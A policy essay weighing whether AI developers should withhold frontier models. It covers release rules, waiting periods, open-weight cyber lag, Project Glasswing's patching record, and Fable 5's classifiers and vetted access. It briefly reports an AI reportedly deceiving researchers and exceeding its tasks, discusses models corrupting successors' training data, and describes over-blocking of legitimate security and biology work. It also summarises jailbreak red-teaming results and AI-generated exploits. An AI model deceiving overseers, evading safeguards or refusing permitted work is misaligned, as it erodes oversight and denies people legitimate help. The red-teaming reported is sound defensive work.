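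The rule would still let companies take as long as they needed to build safeguards before a release, and releasing a guarded version would satisfy it. Anthropic, for example, could have used Mythos for AI research once Fable had been available for long enough. Patel would even accept a public version that refused to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for that purpose during the wait.

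The rule would have been quite demanding for the models of 2026. Anthropic could not have used Mythos 5 to build a successor until 7 September, ninety days after Fable 5's launch, or later if the days Fable 5 was offline did not count. It could never have used Mythos Preview for that purpose, because it never released any version of that model to the public.

Patel argues that a company that does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less with AI research. He compares withholding a model from the public while using it for research to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. He thinks the problems a company must solve before a public release are among those it must solve before letting a model build another. For example, if its monitoring cannot detect a model helping someone make a biological weapon, it probably cannot detect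 agents corrupting the next model's training data.

The objection is persuasive for models that misbehave on their own. GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly deceived researchers and exceeded its assigned tasks, would be a poor choice to supervise the training of its successor. The objection is much less persuasive for misuse. A model that criminals could trick into writing exploits may be reasonably safe in the hands of vetted staff who have no wish to trick it. Releasing it would require safeguards against determined attackers that internal research does not need. So some, but not all, of the problems that make a model unsafe to release also make it unsafe to use internally.

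An uneventful 90 days would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. AdamYedidia found most of the essay convincing but doubted this part. Customers mostly ask for help with their own work and cannot give a model access to the developer's training systems. A model might behave well with customers and badly in the one setting where it could influence its successor, especially if it could tell the two settings apart. Public use would still reveal many ordinary faults that a small group of testers would miss.

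The rule would also have practical problems. A company might technically comply by releasing a model at a prohibitive price, or with so many subjects blocked that the public learned little about it. Regulators would have to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new one, and what counts as building a successor, since developers have used AI for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data.

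### Amodei's waiting period

Patel's rule amends a proposal by Amodei. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen this period considerably.

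Amodei's proposal does not require a public release during the wait, so a company could keep the model secret for 90 days and then use it to develop its successor. This would slow the cycle of self-improvement but leave the gap between internal and public models largely unchanged, and the public would depend on evaluators and risk assessments to learn what the company had. The wait might indirectly encourage release, because a company that cannot yet use its new model for research loses less by selling it. Unlike Patel's rule, the proposal would also let the government block frontier training, internal use and commercial releases when they posed an unacceptable risk.

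Anthropic has voluntarily begun a much shorter version. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

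Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's forecasting model and reported median delays:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
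| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because Anthropic's other research continued, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. All of these numbers come from a speculative model with very wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer period also generously assume that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The numbers are mainly useful for comparing the measures. Delaying a single training run appears to hold back dangerous capabilities less than repeatedly delaying the use of finished models.

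Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, together with an international agreement, because he expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Häggström is harsher. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Amodei thinks stopping would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

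### What an earlier release would cost

Critics of Patel's rule can reply that it would expose the public to the risk of misuse to protect them from a more speculative danger. The AI Futures post concedes that a delay would probably reduce misuse in the near term, and calls the effect over the following one to five years uncertain. It argues that a delay would probably do harm in the longer run, because people would have less experience with powerful AI when they needed it.

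The post judged the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models to be quite low and tentatively concluded that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. That conclusion neglects the smaller harms that Project Glasswing was meant to prevent, since attackers could do a great deal of damage with thousands of unpatched flaws without causing a global catastrophe. The risk judgement also dates from June 2026, and some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought later internal models were far more dangerous.

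The type of hazard also matters. Biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but the post suggests that a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering many defenders. A public release with those refusals may be acceptable if they are reliable. Otherwise, an early release looks hardest to justify in biology.

For misuse alone, the post considers a different strategy. Developers could keep public models well behind the best ones and give the best ones to defenders, so that defenders always had a large advantage. This would be costly, and companies would need the discipline to keep it up for years. If the public models then caught up suddenly, society might be less prepared than if they had improved gradually.

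Releasing a model also helps rivals, who can use it in their own research or distil its outputs. The post calls this acceleration plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public deployment. It shortens the leader's advantage, which matters if the leader would have used that time to make its systems safer. A developer could reduce the problem by blocking frontier AI research in the public version, as Anthropic has tried to do. But then only the developer could use the skill that might give it a lasting lead, which would undo part of the reason for releasing the model.

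### Scrutiny without a public release

If the main problem is that outsiders cannot see what a company is doing, letting a few of them see might be enough. METR's 2025 recommendations take roughly this approach, and companies could follow them without selling the model to anyone. Companies would forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and secure the weights of existing models before building stronger ones. They would also monitor internal use, publish their policies for managing these risks, and protect whistleblowers.

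The AI Futures post says that giving a model to selected researchers, officials and businesses would bring some of the benefits of release but would probably miss most of them. Millions of users can find abilities that a few testers do not think to look for. People also tend to take a technology more seriously once they have used it, and a confidential audit does little to inform voters.

Selected outsiders can still find important problems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Ordinary customers could not have done this, because they have no access to those systems. One expert inside the company may be more useful than many users outside it for identifying the dangers of internal use.

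It is less certain that such experts can inform everybody else. Anthropic let METR freely state its main conclusions about the pace of AI research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, and Anthropic let METR disclose that it had made redactions, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

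The assessment did correct one misleading impression. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company was less sure and thought it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference is small, but nobody outside the company could have known how uncertain it was without access to the private report.

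Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and a model can score well on alignment tests because it learned to pass them in training. Even an evaluator with complete access might therefore be unable to tell whether a model is safe.

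#### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues try to make the claims more definite. They define an internally deployed model by the sensitive work it does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems. A model that the public can also use still counts if it does such work. This is sensible, because a release does not make a model's internal work any less risky. They propose that developers answer questions in four categories:

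| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are far ahead; scores on tests of AI research and coding; the share of internal computing they use |
| Usage | The tasks they perform; how long they work without human direction; how much of the training system's code a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | The monitoring and controls in place; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment |
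| Governance | Who has access; which uses the company forbids; what it does when a model behaves worryingly |

A developer could help outsiders judge the danger of its withheld models by reporting how far they are ahead of its released ones. The length of time that models work unsupervised would indicate how much damage one could do before anybody noticed. A sharp rise in the share of computing power going to internal models could be an early sign that the company was automating its research.

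Disclosure also carries risks. Competitors could learn about a company's research strategy, and might speed up their own work if they saw that it had moved more computing power to internal use. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors in confidence. Developers could report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

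California already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not specify what information about the models they must include. The proposed questions would fill that gap with fairly little effort, and a developer could answer them whether or not it withheld the model. They would do less to address the concentration of power, because a regulator who learns that a company's internal model is far ahead of everyone else's still needs the authority to act.

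## Whether a delay gives defenders useful time

Withholding a model helps defenders only if they repair their systems before attackers get something comparable. How much it helps depends on how long the dangerous capability stays scarce and how much defenders repair in that time. Reasonable estimates of both now exist for cybersecurity.

### How long a skill stays scarce

Attackers can do without a withheld model if they can download an open-weight model with similar capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

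AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 would normally need someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

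The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

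Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

Other groups have measured the gap differently. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also estimates the gap in general ability. Raschka (2026) compared general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, assessed GLM-5.2. The online post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks of various abilities.

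| Source | What it compared | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months for the best model |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's cyber skills | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's overall ability | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | An index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | An index of general ability | 4 months |
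| Raschka, December 2026 | An index of general ability | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind on hacking than on other skills, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The choice of tests probably explains much of this disagreement. Open-weight models also do relatively better on public benchmarks, perhaps because developers prepare for them, so these benchmarks may understate how far behind the models are.

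The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release.

Raschka's figure is the least useful for decisions about withholding. He compared open-weight models only with publicly available closed models, which leaves out Mythos Preview. His figure also measures general ability, and a model can be close to the best on average while lacking one dangerous skill.

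#### Whether rivals matched Mythos

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate how soon open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in April. If those jumps are hard to reproduce, a withheld model might stay ahead of open-weight models longer than usual.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to perform at the level of Mythos 5, just under five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and almost seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. That was slightly sooner than Anthropic expected. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had repeated the company's forecast of 6 to 12 months.

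These tests do not directly measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview's most distinctive skill, which may have spread sooner. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model could also build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has warned policymakers about open-weight models. Barry's estimate also suggests some caution, because counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's August release gives a date before Mythos Preview was announced. GLM-5.3 was probably capable enough to be dangerous without matching Mythos Preview at everything.

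A developer that withheld a leading cyber model in 2026 could expect roughly four to seven months before attackers could download a similar one. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that governments had already given up on keeping cyber capabilities from malicious users. That is a good argument against relying on permanent secrecy, but several months could still be valuable if defenders use them well.

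#### Other ways to lose the head start

A competitor can end the scarcity of a hazardous capability without publishing any weights, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. This is less dangerous than an open-weight release if the competitor's safeguards work.

Distillation is another route. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2, suggested the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion is unproven. If true, it gives some support to withholding, because both models were public and a rival cannot distil a model it cannot query.

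Somebody could also steal the model's weights, or access could leak in more ordinary ways, such as somebody at a partner organisation sharing a login. The developer can at least cut off a leaked login once it notices. Each new partner makes a leak somewhat more likely, so a developer has to balance reaching more defenders against restricting access to the model.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

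Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, is the best evidence of what defenders do with a head start. By 22 May 2026, six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 severe ones, and a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches.

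Outsiders cannot count most of the partners' repairs, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it. The public record is better for the flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software and reported to the projects' maintainers. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from its online dashboard, as quoted by the security site Openwall (2026). The November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

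| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the number of other flaws that maintainers had received as 4,866. The share fixed is then:

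217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%

#### Fixes missing from the ledger

VulnCheck's count is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which listed 629 patched flaws on the same date. Two months earlier, VulnCheck's researcher had found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the ledger, and suspected careless record-keeping (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

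Between those two comparisons, the dashboard's total rose by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. The ledger's slow growth may largely be because Anthropic adds entries in occasional batches and normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details. VulnCheck concluded from the ledger that repairs had almost stopped, but its own tracker lists 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

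Both totals leave out repairs that partners made to their own products. Mozilla, for example, made 271 fixes to Firefox, so a list of 217 cannot include them all.

The number of reported flaws is unreliable too. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, and it warns that these may include false positives. Curl's developers published 34 such reports. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck. A false report needs no patch, so counting it as an unfixed flaw makes the repair effort look worse than it is.

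Many of the reports were also recent. The number of reported but unfixed flaws in the ledger more than doubled between early September and early November. Maintainers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, so the share patched will probably keep rising for a while.

The dashboard's 12% is therefore a better estimate than 4%, though it is still low. Two days after Anthropic took this count, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The release ended nearly seven months of scarcity, and about seven in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched, as far as Anthropic knew.

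#### How much the fixes were worth

A simple count gives every flaw equal weight. One flaw that maintainers fixed was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that show a website is genuine, and so run a convincing fake of a bank's site. Fixing it may have prevented more harm than fixing hundreds of obscure bugs.

Claude tends to exaggerate the severity of what it finds. Garrity reported in September that, among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A defender who relied on Claude's ratings would waste some of the time gained by a delay on minor problems.

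VulnCheck also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it tracked. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because we would also expect few attacks if defenders repaired the flaws before attackers knew about them. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and KIberblick suggests that this helps to explain VulnCheck's sharp tone, but Anthropic has at least as much interest in making the programme look successful.

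### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

A company can find more flaws by paying for more computing power, but almost every later step needs skilled people. Someone has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is dangerous, check that nobody has fixed it already, and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000.

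Hiring more reviewers would only shift the backlog to open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In May, Anthropic reported that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Delays also waste work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before hearing about them from Anthropic.

Anthropic's new scanning service lets projects choose to receive reports that nobody has reviewed. Maintainers then learn of real flaws sooner but must weed out the false reports themselves. According to KIberblick, curl's developers were receiving so many reports from all sources that in late October they began accepting low- and medium-severity ones only in public, where attackers can also read them.

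Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as maintainers had patched through the open-source programme in seven months, even though Opus 4.7 was a public model with weaker hacking skills than Mythos Preview. The customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, and nobody has published a fair comparison. Still, the difference suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs held back open-source security more than a shortage of powerful models did. A developer that wants its delay to help should probably spend more on repairs and less on finding flaws.

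#### The gap between a fix and an update

Even a finished patch can help attackers. Open-source developers often publish code changes before they send users the update, and a model can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this with security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page, and the attacker could then read files and steal saved passwords.

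Defenders need the ability to exploit software flaws to stay scarce until users have installed the patches. Releasing many patches just before a comparable open-weight model appears could leave people who update slowly worse off, because attackers can study each patch to find the flaw it fixes. Software makers can reduce this risk by shipping updates as soon as they publish the fix.

### Who is left out

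In June 2026 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, to roughly 200. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the most advanced tools, so the programme had reached at most about 0.1% of them. In October Anthropic moved its partners into a broader scheme that qualifying security professionals can apply to join.

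Repairs by the biggest software makers also protect their customers, but they do little for an organisation that runs unusual software or lacks the staff to install updates. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* describes an open letter in which more than 100 companies said organisations had only months to prepare. The article mentions hospitals and water treatment plants as likely targets, and reports that an attacker had already used an apparently AI-generated script against US water systems. The companies made no commitments and set no deadlines for helping such organisations.

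Small open-source projects can miss out too. Anthropic's scanning service favours established projects that many other programs depend on, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* states that new projects do not typically qualify. The service is also meant for projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, since more reports would not help an overwhelmed maintainer, but it leaves some of the weakest projects with the least help.

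Restrictions can also hinder defenders who are under attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that safeguards stopped the leading American models from helping Hugging Face investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

### Why biology is different

A head start in biology might be just as short and would probably be much less useful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on biology tasks and refused none of the dual-use tasks.

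Nothing like a software update can protect people from a new virus. Scientists usually have to design a vaccine for the particular pathogen, test it, manufacture it and distribute it, which normally takes years. The first COVID-19 vaccines relied on earlier research into related viruses and took about a year, which was exceptionally fast. Decades of work on HIV have not produced an effective vaccine.

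Improving detection also takes a long time. A network that looks for unfamiliar pathogens in sewage or hospital samples needs laboratories, trained staff and steady funding in many countries. It can warn of an outbreak, but people still have to contain it.

Defenders can also learn less from a dangerous biology model than from a dangerous cybersecurity model. When Mythos Preview finds a flaw, the software's maker knows what to repair. A model that designed new pathogens would produce a list of threats, many with no known treatment, and the list would be dangerous if it leaked.

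A delay of four to seven months would therefore do little to strengthen biological defences. It could still prevent misuse while it lasted, if the model made attacks easier. A delay of several years could be much more valuable, but every developer with a comparable model would have to withhold it too, and a single open-weight release of such a model would end the delay. In the meantime, the most promising preparations are probably those that work against many pathogens, such as stockpiling masks, improving ventilation and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

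## Whether safeguards and vetted access can replace withholding

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can answer most requests, block or redirect the dangerous ones, and lift the blocks for people whose identity and work it has checked. The public gets help with programming or research, and only the hazardous capabilities stay withheld. Compared with withholding the whole model, this recovers most of *B*, the benefit users lose while they wait. But it protects people only if the blocks hold up against attackers, and it helps defenders only if enough of them pass the checks.

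### One model in two versions

The clearest example is the model that Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026 as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and, since the dispute over the hidden limit, frontier AI development. Fable 5 does not answer the requests they detect, and in most cases the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 has no cyber classifiers, and at first only Project Glasswing partners could use it.

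Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in her company's web server. Anthropic's system card describes what happens next:

1. A probe examines Fable 5's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic.
2. If the probe detects nothing suspicious, Fable 5 answers normally. A request for an exploit probably will look suspicious, so the probe passes the conversation to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful cyber requests.
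3. This second classifier decides whether to block Fable 5, taking the probe's verdict into account.
4. After a block in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and a notice tells the programmer so. If she is using her own software through the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless she has set up a fallback.
5. Opus 4.8 may refuse too, because it has weaker cyber safeguards of its own.

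If her employer were a Glasswing partner, she could send the same request to Mythos 5 and would probably get the exploit. The classifiers cannot detect whether she owns the server, so Anthropic set them to block dual-use requests from everyone.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes a large difference to an attacker. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each 250 attempts at turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, in a test that left out some of the browser's protections. Mythos 5 succeeded 88% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 9% of the time. Anyone could already use Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 adds little risk if it reliably hands hacking requests to that model.

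The handover is not always immediate. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can exploit flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the classifiers fired in 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps out of a possible 300. An attacker would therefore get some help from the stronger model before the handover.

Anthropic made the biology safeguards broader still. Its earlier models blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One reason was an exercise in which six teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team. Six teams are too few to prove much,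 but the result suggests that the model can sometimes substitute for rare expertise, which a weapons programme might lack.

### How well the blocks hold

A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak, which works for most or all tasks in a field, is more worrying than one that works for a single task. Before the launch, Anthropic asked several outside groups to test the cyber safeguards for both kinds.

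| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5 | Two to three days | Answers to single hacking questions and some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete a long attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Jailbreaks for two of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
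| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | A jailbreak for exploiting a Firefox flaw and others for simpler tasks, but no universal one |

AISI's result deserves the most weight because its testers are skilled and attacked the final version of Fable 5's safeguards. They found their first jailbreak within a few hours and were still improving it when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that this time does not measure the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because participants lacked some of the tools that real attackers would have.

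Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful requests. This suggests that the safeguards can stop amateurs who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it is little evidence that they would stop people who can invent new ones, as AISI did.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker and ran it against several models. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their normal safeguards on. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%. The safeguards had clearly improved, though Anthropic designed both the attacker and the defences.

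Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is a fairly modest standard, since a well-funded group could keep trying for months. The company plans to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect and block them before anyone uses them at scale. It can do this only because it runs the model itself. The plan also helps explain the 30-day retention rule, since some attacks become visible only across many requests.

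### The change of mind in June

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) said the company had changed its position in less than three months. That is correct counting from April, but Anthropic had repeated the old position only a week before the launch.

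Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt more confident in its guardrails (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The test results give this some support, but most of the improvement must have come before 2 June. The public bug bounty had already received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, and Trajectory Labs had tested an earlier version of the safeguards before spending five days adapting its attack to the final one. Anthropic was probably close to finishing them when it wrote that nobody had such safeguards, so the statement may have been technically true, but it gave a misleading idea of how far away a release was.

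Anthropic also seems to have relaxed its requirement that safeguards be precise. On 2 June it said that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, because cybersecurity has helpful uses as well as harmful ones. A week later it released safeguards that it considered strong but admitted were imprecise. It had decided to block too much at first so that it could launch sooner, then narrow the blocks later. This seems a reasonable trade, since most people never ask for an exploit, but the excess blocking falls on security workers and biologists.

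### Harmless requests that get blocked

Anthropic's early data showed that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Most of those sessions were probably harmless. If one session in 1,000 came from somebody with bad intentions, and the classifiers caught every one of these while firing in 5% of all sessions, only 2% of the sessions they interrupted would be malicious.

The system card gives a much lower figure for wrongly refused requests. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% in Anthropic's own app. But these requests covered 16 policy areas, many of them unrelated to hacking or biology, and harmless questions passed to Opus 4.8 presumably did not count as refusals. Both rates would therefore hardly change even if Opus 4.8, the weaker model, answered every question a virologist asked.

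The loss is small for most users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the November version of Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while the November version of the less guarded Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Biologists could lose much more. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster, while outside biologists who used Fable 5 mostly got answers from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic later loosened these blocks after customers complained, which suggests the blocks had caught a lot of ordinary work.

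Security companies have described the problem too. Reclaim Security says that a model's default safeguards often classify defensive research as an attacker's work, and Tamnoon calls these safeguards "a real barrier" for security teams. Both companies were announcing that Anthropic had approved them for fuller access, so they had a reason to stress its value. Their complaint is still believable, because safeguards had stopped Hugging Face from using leading American models to investigate the July break-in.

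### Who gets fuller access

Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program for security workers, which began in April and at first reduced the safeguards on Opus models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers on 6 October, all of which include Mythos. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
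|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who checks | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
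| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must provide evidence of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate, and of its members' skill, such as professional qualifications or published research. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing partners into the Specialized tier.

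These checks can confirm a person's identity and occupation but not their intentions. An approved employee could misuse the model, or a criminal could steal the employee's login. Anthropic therefore keeps some blocks in place for every tier, including those on extortion and the mass destruction of data. It normally stores approved users' traffic to look for misuse. Applicants must also state that they meet certain security requirements, such as replacing the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days.

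Wider access brings back some of the risk. If Anthropic approved 1,000 organisations for Red Team Access and each used all 75 places, 75,000 people could use the model to write exploits. At the illustrative one-in-a-million chance of disaster per user used earlier, the overall risk would be about 7%, compared with 63% for a million members of the public. Vetting should lower the chance that each user causes a disaster, though nobody has measured by how much.

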